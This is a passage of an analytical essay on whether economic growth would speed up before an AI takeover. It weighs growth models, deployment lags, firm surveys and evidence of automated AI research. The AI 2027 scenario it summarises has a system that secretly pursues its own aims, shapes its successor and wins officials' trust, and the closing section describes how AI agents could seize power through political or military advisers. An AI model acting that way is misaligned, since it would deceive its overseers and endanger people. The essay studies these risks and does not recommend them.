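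Potlogea and Ho used GATE, a model of AI development and economic growth from the research organisation Epoch AI, to estimate how much of the economy AI would have to automate before growth accelerated. With its standard settings, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% requires AI to automate roughly 50–70% of tasks.

These results allow for bottlenecks. GATE includes a parameter, ρ, that governs how far the tasks AI can't do hold back the rest, and lower values mean tighter bottlenecks. The standard value is −0.65. Potlogea and Ho then added three further obstacles:

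- AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, so they invest less.
- Investors are unsure whether AI can ever automate more than 30% of tasks.
- Workers whose tasks AI takes over cannot move to other tasks.

With all three in place, growth still reaches 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks. That matches the fastest growth of the East Asian economies in the twentieth century.

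A rough calculation shows why partial automation can matter so much. With ρ = −0.65 and no workers changing tasks, unlimited AI labour on 40% of tasks would multiply the effective supply of labour by 0.6^(1/ρ), or about 2.2. That supply would grow by about 17% a year if AI took over those tasks within five years, and by about 8% a year if it took ten.

This result supports Christiano against Kokotajlo's guess that AI would have to automate perhaps 30% of tasks before world growth accelerated. With GATE's standard settings, growth is already far above 9% when AI has automated that share, so it accelerates with less automation than Kokotajlo guessed. With the three obstacles added, his guess looks about right.

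GATE is much less informative about timing because it omits the slow spread of new technology through the economy, the robots that manual work would require, and the market power that might let AI companies restrict supply. Each of these omissions probably makes growth come too early in the model. GATE also omits general productivity growth and the kind of software intelligence explosion in which AI improves rapidly without much economic growth. These two omissions have the opposite effect, and the second leaves out one of the main ways takeover could come first.

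The model's near-term results are also hard to believe. Its standard settings give 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves considered extremely unlikely. The same settings imply that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, fifty times the Stargate commitment. GATE is reasonable evidence that widespread automation would accelerate growth well before AI could do everything, but poor evidence that growth would accelerate soon after AI became capable of the work.

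### Stated odds

Christiano has become less confident of a slow takeoff. In his 2018 essay, he gave a 30% chance to a fast one by his own test, and he gave about the same figure in the discussion after the 2021 debate. He raised it to 40–50% in his later reply about the additive model. Almost all the increase went to cases near the boundary, like the rows for r = 4 and r = 5. He put less than 10% on the much more abrupt scenarios that Yudkowsky's side had described.

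In the discussion of the 2021 debate, Kokotajlo gave about an 85% chance to a fast takeoff by the same test. Yudkowsky gave no figure, but he endorsed a list of conditions necessary for a four-year doubling. AI would have to become economically transformative years before superintelligence, developers would have to choose to build it, firms would have to exploit it widely, and regulators would have to let them. These conditions are not independent, since the profits that attract developers also attract firms and put pressure on regulators. Multiplying the probabilities in a long list like this can therefore understate the chance that all the conditions are met. Six conditions with an 80% chance each would have only a 26% chance of all being met if they were independent.

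Expectations about dates explain part of the disagreement. Christiano thought transformative AI most likely to arrive in the 2030s, which left time for weaker systems to spread. If the first one-year doubling instead begins in January 2030, a slow takeoff would typically require growth to average 19% a year from the start of 2026. If growth in 2026 is only 3%, it would have to average 25% a year over the next three years. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years may therefore predict a fast takeoff while agreeing with Christiano about how useful the weaker systems would be.

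## Why new AI capability may take years to raise output

Whether growth accelerates before a takeover depends on both how useful AI is and how quickly it spreads. The deployment lag is the time between an AI capability existing and people using it widely enough to noticeably affect output. This lag is the main part of the growth delay, L_G, in Kokotajlo's argument.

Suppose a laboratory demonstrates an AI system that can settle insurance claims as well as an experienced clerk. Before the system can raise national output, it has to become cheaper than the clerk, insurers have to reorganise their offices around it, regulators have to accept its decisions, and the laboratory has to be willing to sell it. Some of these delays can overlap, but one long delay is enough to hold up the whole process.

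### The price of machine work

A system that impresses people in a demonstration may cost far more than anyone would pay for routine work. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a preliminary paper by two Stanford economists, give a simple rule for when this changes. A firm hands a task to a machine once

ψ_k / r ≥ ψ_l / w.

Here ψ_k and ψ_l are the amounts of the task that a machine and a worker can do in an hour, r is the hourly cost of the machine, and w is the hourly wage. A machine that settles ten claims an hour for $100 is no cheaper than a clerk who settles three an hour for $30, since both cost $10 a claim.

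If the system's cost falls smoothly, firms switch when it equals the cost of a clerk, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. Productivity rises afterwards, as the system keeps improving faster than the clerk would have. Output would therefore rise gradually even if every insurer adopted the system on the first day it made financial sense.

AI could take years to become cheap enough to compete with human workers, or it could happen sooner. Kokotajlo's hypothetical system, which costs $10,000 per hour of thought, would have to become 200 times cheaper to compete with a worker paid $50 an hour. That would take nearly eight years if the price halved every year. But prices can fall faster. Ramp, a financial platform that tracks the payments of more than 85,000 American companies, found that the average price of processing a million tokens (the chunks of text that AI companies bill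 for) fell by 21% in October 2026, according to Inc. Russia (2026). At that rate, a 200-fold fall would take less than two years. However, one month is a very short record, and the average also falls when customers switch to weaker models.

### Reorganisation and the productivity J-curve

Electricity is the best-known example of a useful technology that was slow to raise productivity. The economist Paul David found that electrification raised the productivity of American factories only in the 1920s, about four decades after it began (as summarised by the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa in *Парадоксът на 2026*, 2026). Steam power had reached the machines through shafts and belts, which determined where each machine stood. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and left the rest of the factory unchanged. Productivity jumped once they redesigned their factories to suit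 electric power.

Computers followed a similar course. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that they were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American labour productivity growth eventually rose to 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004, then slowed to 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2016 (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2017, *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*). Even at the height of the computer boom, growth was far below 9%.

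Brynjolfsson and his co-authors tried to explain why productivity grew slowly in the 2010s while AI improved quickly. They considered whether the hopes for AI were false, whether the statistics missed the gains, and whether a few firms captured the gains and wasted much of them fighting over their shares. They thought delay was the most important explanation. It takes time to build enough of a new technology to affect a whole economy, and for firms to discover and pay for the other changes it requires, such as new skills and new ways of organising work.

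Much of this spending buys know-how, which national accounts mostly leave out. Suppose an insurer has 100 employees, who each bring in $100,000 a year. For two years, ten of them stop handling claims to retrain their colleagues and redesign the office around AI. Sales fall from $10 million to $9 million with the same staff, so measured productivity falls by 10%, even though the insurer is producing about $1 million worth of know-how each year. In the third year the ten return to their old work, and the know-how raises sales to $11.5 million. Measured productivity is now 28% above its low point. Part of that rise is the return on the $2 million the insurer invested, but the statistics count all of it as productivity growth.

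Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson later named this dip followed by a larger rise the productivity J-curve. Weak productivity figures can therefore be a sign that firms are preparing for faster growth. But the effect can't hide a very large acceleration for long. For an economy growing at 9% to appear to grow at 3%, unmeasured investment would have to rise by roughly 6% of GDP in the first year and by a similar amount every year after that.

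Many firms that use AI have not reorganised around it. In August 2026, Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 small-business owners who had been through its entrepreneurship programme. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. These owners aren't representative of all small businesses, and may well be keener than most on new tools.

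### Regulation and withheld systems

Regulation can keep people involved in a task that AI could do alone, for example by requiring an employee to sign every refused claim. It can also impose a wait that better technology doesn't shorten, as in Yudkowsky's vaccine example.

There is little direct evidence of how much regulation is delaying AI now. In a U.S. Chamber of Commerce report, which Texas Border Business summarised in *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026), six in ten small businesses worried about litigation and compliance costs from differing state laws on privacy and AI. But the Chamber lobbies for business, two thirds of the small businesses in its report already used AI, and a business can worry about these costs without delaying its use of AI. Yudkowsky's expectation that regulators will keep AI out of most of the economy therefore relies mainly on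 cases such as vaccines and self-driving cars.

A developer may also choose not to sell its best system because it fears misuse, wants to stop rivals from copying the system, or finds it more valuable for its own research, or because a government insists on secrecy. Growth is then delayed by the period of secrecy plus the time customers later need to put the system to use. The more useful the system becomes, the more revenue the developer gives up each month by withholding it. This is a reason to expect commercial secrecy to be short, and it fits Christiano's rough 5% chance that hoarding would stop growth from accelerating. The reason is weaker where a government controls the system and cares more about military advantage than revenue.

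### Weak links

Even cheap, legal and well-integrated AI may raise output only modestly, because production also depends on tasks that AI hasn't sped up, which economists call weak links. An insurer that can decide a claim in seconds may still have to wait a week for somebody to inspect a flooded house.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, output depends on the amounts of many tasks:

Y = (Σ α_i Y_i^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

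Y_i is the amount of task i, and α_i is its importance. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so a task's term shrinks towards zero as its amount grows without limit. The remaining terms keep output finite. If AI makes tasks with a share s of total costs free and unlimited, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

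(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

At σ = 1/2, this is 1/(1 − s). If tasks that make up 30% of costs become free, output is multiplied by 1/0.7, a 43% increase. Spread over ten years, this one-time gain adds about 3.6% a year, raising an economy's growth rate from 3% to about 6.7%. Growth would reach 9% only if the change took about six years or less, and it would return to 3% once the change was complete.

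The size of the gain depends heavily on σ:

| Elasticity (σ) | All software tasks (2% of GDP) | 30% of tasks by cost | All cognitive tasks (a third of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 13% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 43% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 192% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3, at which unlimited output of every cognitive task would raise GDP by only 18%.

The formula probably understates the gain, because it holds the amount of every other task fixed. Clerks who no longer settle claims could retrain as inspectors. If all the freed workers and equipment moved to the remaining tasks and were just as productive there, the exponent would be 1/(1−σ) instead of σ/(1−σ). In the 30% example with σ = 1/2, output would then rise by 104% instead of 43%. Over ten years, that would add 7.4% a year and push total growth above 9%. Few clerks could become electricians that easily, so the true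 gain probably lies between the two figures. Retraining would also add another delay.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which machines gradually take over more tasks, including research, so that automation produces ideas that lead to more automation. In one version, AI keeps machines improving about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers at the tasks they do, as they have historically in American business. Growth rises from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than without the acceleration.

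The other version assumes that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, with a gap of 9.5 points a year. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 if machines can eventually do everything, but not if people must always do some essential tasks. This version is more a thought experiment than a forecast, since its growth starts at 4.2%, well above recent US growth.

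These results depend on some rough measurements. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms had automated in each period, a step they call "heroic". The simulations also base their rates of improvement on older machines. If AI learns the remaining tasks much faster than computers took over earlier ones, weak links will disappear sooner than in either version.

### What firms report

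The best figures on how many American firms use AI come from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The survey goes to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks, from a sample of 1.2 million (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). It originally asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that 3.7% said yes in September 2023 and about 10% in late 2025.

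In November 2025 the Bureau changed its question to cover AI use in any business function, so the older figures aren't comparable with the newer ones. The share of firms using AI under the new question rose from 17.3% that month to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the Census data by the consultant Kent Applied. At that pace, half of firms would be using AI in about three years. The Bureau then replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question, following an executive order. The latest figures are harder to interpret because the share of firms answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*.

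Other measures of AI use are higher. Larger firms use AI more, so the 18% of firms that used it around the end of 2025 employed 32% of workers, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper. More than half of the businesses in Ramp's data were paying for AI by September 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), but Ramp's customers are more inclined than most firms to use digital tools.

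Companies that pay for AI may also use very little of it. The median company in Ramp's data spent about $16 per employee in October 2026, compared with about $10,200 among the top 1% of spenders. Both would count as users in a yes-or-no survey. Engineering departments accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a purpose, so most companies' other departments have barely begun to use AI.

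The effects on earnings and productivity are smaller still. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, reported in Fullstory's *58 AI adoption statistics for enterprise leaders in 2026* (2026), nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one function, and 44% said they were scaling it across the enterprise, up from 38% a year earlier. But only 37% reported a positive effect on earnings before interest and taxes. These are respondents' own judgements, and higher earnings needn't mean higher national output, because a firm can earn more by taking customers from a rival.

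*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of firms used AI, about nine in ten executives said it had not affected their firm's productivity over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by a total of 1.4% over the next three. The Japanese site @IT reported in *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) that 60% of firms expected no effect, so the average depends on an optimistic minority. 24 Chasa reported that a revision in October 2026 covered nearly 9,000 executives in seven countries, who put AI's past contribution to yearly productivity growth at 0.2%. By comparison, world growth would have to rise by about six percentage points to reach 9%.

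### More code, few more releases

A short deployment lag should be easiest to find in software, because developers took up AI early and can distribute software almost for free. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data from 2022 to 2026 on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. They chose controls from the previous year because many developers who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately.

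The tools were autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types; agents that write code alongside the developer; and agents that work on their own until they finish a task. Together, their effect shrank at almost every step towards a finished product:

| Stage | Activity after adopting all the tools, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
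| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A 180% rise in commits came with only a 30% rise in releases. Demirer and his co-authors attribute the gap to the stages where people still have to review and approve the work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, close to Jones and Tonetti's 0.3.

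Demirer and colleagues also found that four large app marketplaces had more new apps but no increase in total usage. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them, but the researchers couldn't tell which. Their study excludes software that companies write for themselves, where AI might be adding more value. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, so some may have started using them just as they became busier. But the researchers found no sign of this in the adopters' earlier activity, and it wouldn't by itself explain why the effect shrinks from stage to stage.

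### Will the lag shrink?

Christiano replies to the historical cases that AI products have far shorter development cycles than electric motors or early computers. Manufacturers had to build, ship and install every motor, but an AI company can offer a new model to all its customers on the same day. An insurer that has prepared its records for one model can reuse most of that work for the next.

More capable AI may also speed up its own adoption. It could write the software that connects it to an insurer's records, train the staff and help redesign the office. A system that does a clerk's whole job may also need less reorganisation than one that drafts letters for the clerk to check, because it replaces an employee in an existing process.

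Some of the recent evidence supports him. Demirer and his co-authors found that autocomplete alone raised releases by 10%, a third of the effect of all the tools combined. They also found that the effects of AI tools followed the launches of major models, so developers put better models to use quickly. At least some firms can also take up a new use of AI within months. In Ramp's data, customer support grew from 0.8% of companies' AI spending in June 2026 to 13.3% in October.

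A short development cycle speeds up only the supplier's part of the process, and most of the delay with electricity was on the customer's side. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors expected longer lags for technologies that require more far-reaching changes, which suggests that more powerful AI could take longer to absorb. Suppose developers release a new generation of AI every six months and firms need three years to reorganise around each one. The economy is then always six generations behind the best AI. Releasing one every three months would put it twelve generations behind, and would make a takeover before growth accelerates more likely.

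New companies built around AI from the start could avoid reorganising, but they would still have to grow. A company that starts with 0.1% of a market needs about nine years to reach half of it if its share doubles every year, and nearly six if its share triples.

Researchers could settle the disagreement most directly by measuring the lag for successive generations of AI. For a particular job, they could record when a model first does it reliably for less than a worker costs, and when half the firms that could use such a model do. If Christiano is right, the lag between these dates will shrink as AI improves. If it stays at several years, or lengthens as AI takes on larger parts of a firm's work, the electricity comparison is a better guide.

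Comparing new firms with old ones would help to separate the causes. Companies founded around AI should soon produce far more per worker than established rivals if reorganisation is the main obstacle, but both should run into similar limits if the main obstacle is weak links. In software, Christiano's view would gain support if releases and usage began to catch up with the amount of code. If the J-curve applies, productivity at firms that reorganised early should rise after the initial dip. If it still hasn't risen several years later, the weak results so far are more likely due to small benefits than to delayed ones.

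## AI research that accelerates inside the laboratories

AI companies can put a new system to work much sooner than an insurer can. They already know the system, do most of their research on computers, and rarely have to wait for a regulator. AI could therefore speed up AI research while other firms are still reorganising around an older model. Faster research would widen the gap between the best systems and those used in the rest of the economy.

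Faster AI research would barely raise measured world output, because so few people do the work. Only thousands of researchers work on the most advanced AI, according to GovAI's September 2026 paper *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* Suppose there are 5,000 of them and each costs $1 million a year, for a total of $5 billion, or 0.005% of a world output of $100 trillion. If AI let them do ten times as much research, and statisticians valued all of it at the old price, world output would rise by 0.045%. But the extra research could bring forward AI systems that would otherwise have been years away.

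AI companies spend heavily on computers, and building data centres adds to GDP. But better software can get more out of existing computers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) defines a software intelligence explosion as a process in which AI systems become dramatically more capable by improving their own designs, training methods and data, without better chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* compares this process with loops in which AI also improves chip technology or expands the whole industrial base. GDP growth is more likely to accelerate alongside AI capability if the loop involves factory production. The software loop would be the hardest to see in GDP, and it would concentrate power among the owners of the chips and algorithms.

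Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains that the speed of such a loop depends on the time between generations as well as the size of each improvement. If one generation takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of generations can fit within a year, compared with only two if every generation takes six months. In practice, training and experiments take time, which would limit how short a generation could get.

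Developers may also keep their best research systems to themselves. Field (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. That would further delay the acceleration in GDP growth without slowing the research.

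GDP growth could stay ordinary even if developers sold access to every model they built. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve AI algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. Only the narrow ones are needed for the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. AI might improve quickly at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as optimising code or proving theorems, but slowly at messier work.

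A narrow acceleration would directly make an early takeover more likely only if the AI's skills included those a takeover needs. An AI that was very good only at making training cheaper would not be a direct threat, but it might discover a better way for AI to learn and so quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

In 2023 Davidson published a draft model of how long the transition to human-level AI would take. Like Cotra's, it starts from the computation needed to train an AI that can do every cognitive task as well as a professional. His median estimate was 10³⁶ operations with 2020 algorithms. The other inputs are how quickly better algorithms reduce that requirement and how quickly the largest training runs grow as chips get cheaper and companies spend more. Cotra had assumed steady progress in algorithms and hardware, but Davidson made both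 depend on research effort and let AI do a growing share of the research.

He measured the transition from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could do 100%. His best guess was that the second system would need 10,000 times as much "effective compute", which is computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If effective compute grows by a factor of m each year, crossing the gap takes

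T = ln 10,000 / ln m

years. That is 5.7 years at fivefold growth, three years at 22-fold growth and two years at 100-fold growth. Davidson thought that growth would probably exceed fivefold and could reach 100-fold.

Automated research is one of the main reasons for such fast growth. Davidson expected that when AI could do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, it would already have automated 20% to 40% of those in AI research, making that research 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast. In his simulations, this kind of automation shortened the whole transition by a factor of about 2.5. He expected AI research to be automated before the wider economy because it faces fewer delays and less regulation. A laboratory might also prefer to use its best system to build a better one rather than sell it.

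His estimates, all conditional on human-level AI arriving by 2100, were:

| Length of transition | All cognitive tasks | All cognitive tasks, if training needs only about 10³¹ operations | AI research tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 25% | 40% | 10% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 90% | 70% |

The transition in the last column is longer because it is measured from an earlier point, when AI can do only 20% of AI research and has not yet sped it up much.

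These figures all concern what AI could do. Davidson thought that expanding AI's deployment from 20% to more than 95% of economic tasks would take about ten years if the AI served people's aims. He expected significantly superhuman AI within a year of the end of the transition in capabilities, as Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes. On his central estimates, superhuman AI would therefore exist before most of the deployment had happened.

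Even so, Davidson thought there was only about a 15% chance that AI's economic impact would be less than $3 trillion a year when the first system capable of disempowering humanity appeared. He reasoned that automating about 6% of cognitive tasks would be enough to reach $3 trillion, and that AI would probably be able to do more than 85% of them before it could disempower humanity. But $3 trillion is only about 3% of world output. Even if all of it arrived in a single year, growth would rise from 3% to about 6%, still short of Kokotajlo's 9%. On Davidson's assumptions, the chance that AI becomes capable of disempowering humanity before growth reaches 9% is therefore higher than 15%, perhaps much higher.

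These estimates are from 2023, and Davidson described his probabilities as still very much in flux. The model's median date for human-level AI was 2043, and Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes that date as now feeling late. In 2025 John Crox published a critical assessment of the model using data on AI progress from 2020 to 2025 that Davidson didn't have. If human-level AI is closer because it needs less computation than Davidson thought, his model also implies a faster transition, and the middle column of the table is the better guide.

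### The order of events in AI 2027

The AI 2027 scenario describes, month by month, how AI might speed up AI research before the wider economy. A fictional company, OpenBrain, builds AI mainly to do AI research. In early 2026, its systems speed up algorithmic progress by 50%. A year later, an unreleased successor triples the pace. By September 2027, copies of a system better than any human researcher make about a year's worth of progress every week.

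The economy changes much more slowly during this time. Share prices rise 30% in 2026, and junior programmers struggle to find work. In July 2027 OpenBrain releases a cheaper model that can replace many remote workers. Only about two months later, the company has a much more capable system that secretly pursues its own aims.

In the ending where OpenBrain carries on, that system designs its successor to serve those aims, and officials come to trust the successor's advice. Robot factories and extraordinary growth follow in 2028, and the AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. Growth therefore accelerates about two years before the killing, but by then it is too late for anyone who waited for the growth figures to prevent it.

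As in Kokotajlo's fork argument, whether a decisive AI transformation comes before GDP growth accelerates depends on how much time passes between widely useful AI and dangerous AI. In this scenario, the gap is only two months.

### Automating research or automating everything

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that widespread automation of ordinary work would come before AI could take over research, and would be worth more. American labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022, and R&D by private firms contributed only about 0.2 percentage points of that. Including public research raises the contribution to roughly 0.4 points, or a fifth of the total. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so most of the money to be made from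 automation is outside research.

Erdil and Barnett also argued that researchers need many of the same abilities as other workers, including managing long projects, cooperating with colleagues and handling equipment. They judged that only six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do required abstract reasoning alone, and that only one of those six was among the five most important tasks. On their view, by the time AI could do a researcher's whole job, it could also do most other jobs, and the public would already have lived through several disruptive waves of automation.

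The argument about the economic value of research doesn't settle whether a decisive AI transformation or faster GDP growth would come first. If research contributes little to growth, AI research could accelerate enormously without raising GDP, as Kokotajlo's side expects. Growth comes first only if Erdil and Barnett are right about the abilities that AI research requires. The comparison with medical scientists is weak evidence for that, because AI researchers don't prepare tissue samples. The need to carry out long projects and cooperate with others is better evidence, because the two professions share it.

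Critics replied that AI research is a likely candidate for early automation, even among jobs done entirely on a computer. AI researchers earn so much that even an expensive AI could be worth using in their place. Researchers, unlike surgeons, also don't have to be reliable every time, because one excellent idea can make up for many bad ones. AI companies understand the work and have years of their own records to train on. Governments may also care more about research with military uses than about the larger profits from automating shops and offices.

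Erdil and Barnett's other objection, that better ideas can't fully replace the chips needed for experiments, is harder to answer. They pointed to an estimate that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. If ideas and experiments substitute for each other just as poorly, a software-only acceleration would end before efficiency had risen tenfold. Nobody has a good estimate for AI research. But algorithms improve about threefold a year, so even a gain of nearly tenfold would amount to two years of ordinary progress, which could be enough to reach dangerous systems if they were already close.

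### What the laboratories reported in 2026

Evidence from AI companies suggests that they are automating research before most firms automate anything. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes how the company's staff went from writing all their own code, to copying short snippets from chatbots, to using agents that write and edit whole files. According to GovAI, Anthropic reported by August 2026 that AI completed 26% of its internal AI R&D with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. In September, OpenAI reported that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days.

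If AI did 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be 1/0.74 times as fast, a gain of 35%. The gain would be smaller if the automated work had not been holding up the rest, and larger if AI also helped people with the other 74%.

Other company figures mostly measure activity. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August, which would come to $150,000 over 250 working days. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But lines of code can be a very misleading measure of results, as the small rise in software releases on GitHub showed.

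Direct tests have been less impressive. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, used a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had already made the training 33 times faster, and METR estimated that a further 1% would cost about $2,500 in human work. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each, enough to pay people for an improvement of about 4%. The models made only small contributions, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to robots that pick the low-hanging apples. If the comparison is right, a burst of automated discoveries could soon end.

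In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the futurist Ramez Naam makes a broader criticism of forecasts based on benchmarks, using data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than AI 2027 or the trend in METR's benchmark implied. He argues that benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark, and that real research is messier.

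Naam uses little data from Anthropic because the company has published less of it. Limited published data is a general problem. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* found in January 2026 that evidence about automated AI research came almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company disclosures.

### Whether the feedback sustains itself

AI that helps to improve AI doesn't necessarily cause a runaway process. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. In their model, it does if

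r × e × c > 1.

Here r is the return to research, or how much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort. The term e is how much research effort increases for a given increase in AI capability, and c is how much capability increases for a given improvement in algorithms.

They set r at 1 because the efficiency of algorithms and the inputs to research had each been growing about threefold a year. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks, which gave c a value of about 6.5. The process therefore sustains itself if e exceeds 1/6.5, or about 0.15, meaning that each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by at least 15%. One point separates Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 from Claude Opus 4.8.

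They estimated that each point actually raised productivity by about 9%. Anthropic's staff had reported that AI made them four times as productive, and the company's models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when AI did not clearly help. A fourfold gain compounded over 16 points is about 9% per point. The staff probably overestimated their gains. If AI had only doubled their productivity, each point would have added about 4.4%.

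But 9% is an average, and each point has probably become more valuable over time. If the value of a point rose steadily from zero, the latest point would be worth about twice the average, or roughly 17%, which is above the threshold. If productivity doubled rather than quadrupled, the latest point would be worth about 9%, well below the threshold. The calculation therefore doesn't rule out that the process had already become self-sustaining by mid-2026. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

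Estimates also differ greatly on how much stronger the feedback would have to be to sustain itself. Cunningham and his co-authors' figures imply a factor of less than two. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates a factor of five to ten.

The September paper published by GovAI expresses more concern. Its authors include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. It argues that full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers and compress years of progress into months or less. It also argues that preliminary evidence suggests the feedback could overcome diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate. But it accepts that these obstacles, or a shortage of hardware, might prevent an explosion, as the Greek site InfoCom reported.

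Newer evidence has strengthened the case for an acceleration. On 5 November 2026, METR published a report by four researchers who had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They concluded that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of AI itself, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on the blog thezvi, gives the uncertainty range as about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. The acceleration is much clearer when Anthropic's unreleased models are included, so outsiders who saw only its products could have missed it. The conclusion is hard to check because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying that it could help competitors.

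Algorithmic progress could double in speed without becoming self-sustaining. In Cunningham and his co-authors' model, if the product r × e × c equals a number L below 1, feedback eventually multiplies the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by 1/(1 − L), with training computation held fixed. Their estimate for e gives an L of about 0.56, so progress would eventually be about 2.3 times as fast as without feedback, but it would slow down if companies stopped adding people and computers.

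Several people in the older dispute have nevertheless become much more alarmed. Kokotajlo now expects the intelligence explosion in 2027. Christiano, who had long expected growth to accelerate before any catastrophe, said there was a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a post on the blog thezvi, reports that he thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and wants developers to pause.

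A takeover that soon would almost certainly come before world output had grown by 9% in a year. Firms would have had only months to deploy the systems responsible, too little time even with the short product cycles Christiano expected. He was describing a possibility, so he may still think growth is more likely to come first overall. But in the case he now fears most urgently, there would be no warning in the growth figures.

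## Seizing power without a large share of the economy

In the simple additive model, a takeover before growth reached 9% would have to succeed while AI's output was at most a few per cent of people's output. That may be possible, since people often hold power over things they didn't produce. A general commands an army without owning the factories that equip it, and an adviser can steer a president while spending almost nothing. Faster research inside the laboratories could give AI systems the necessary skills, but they would still need some way to direct people or their machines.

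### Takeover by AI agents

An AI system with its own aims could run a political or military campaign. It would need to be very good at strategy and persuasion, and have access to people or weapons that could act for it. It might not need any new physical technology. In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Kokotajlo suggests that better software for military drones, missile defence, intelligence work and propaganda might be enough. He imagines one human faction with AI advisers defeating another, and the advisers ending up in charge.

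Such a campaign could be cheap. Kokotajlo's hypothetical adviser to a political faction costs $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, less than 0.0004% of a world output of $100 trillion. Kokotajlo suspects that war could be quicker than rebuilding an economy, and that politics could be quicker still but less predictable. A war might also lower output before anyone won.

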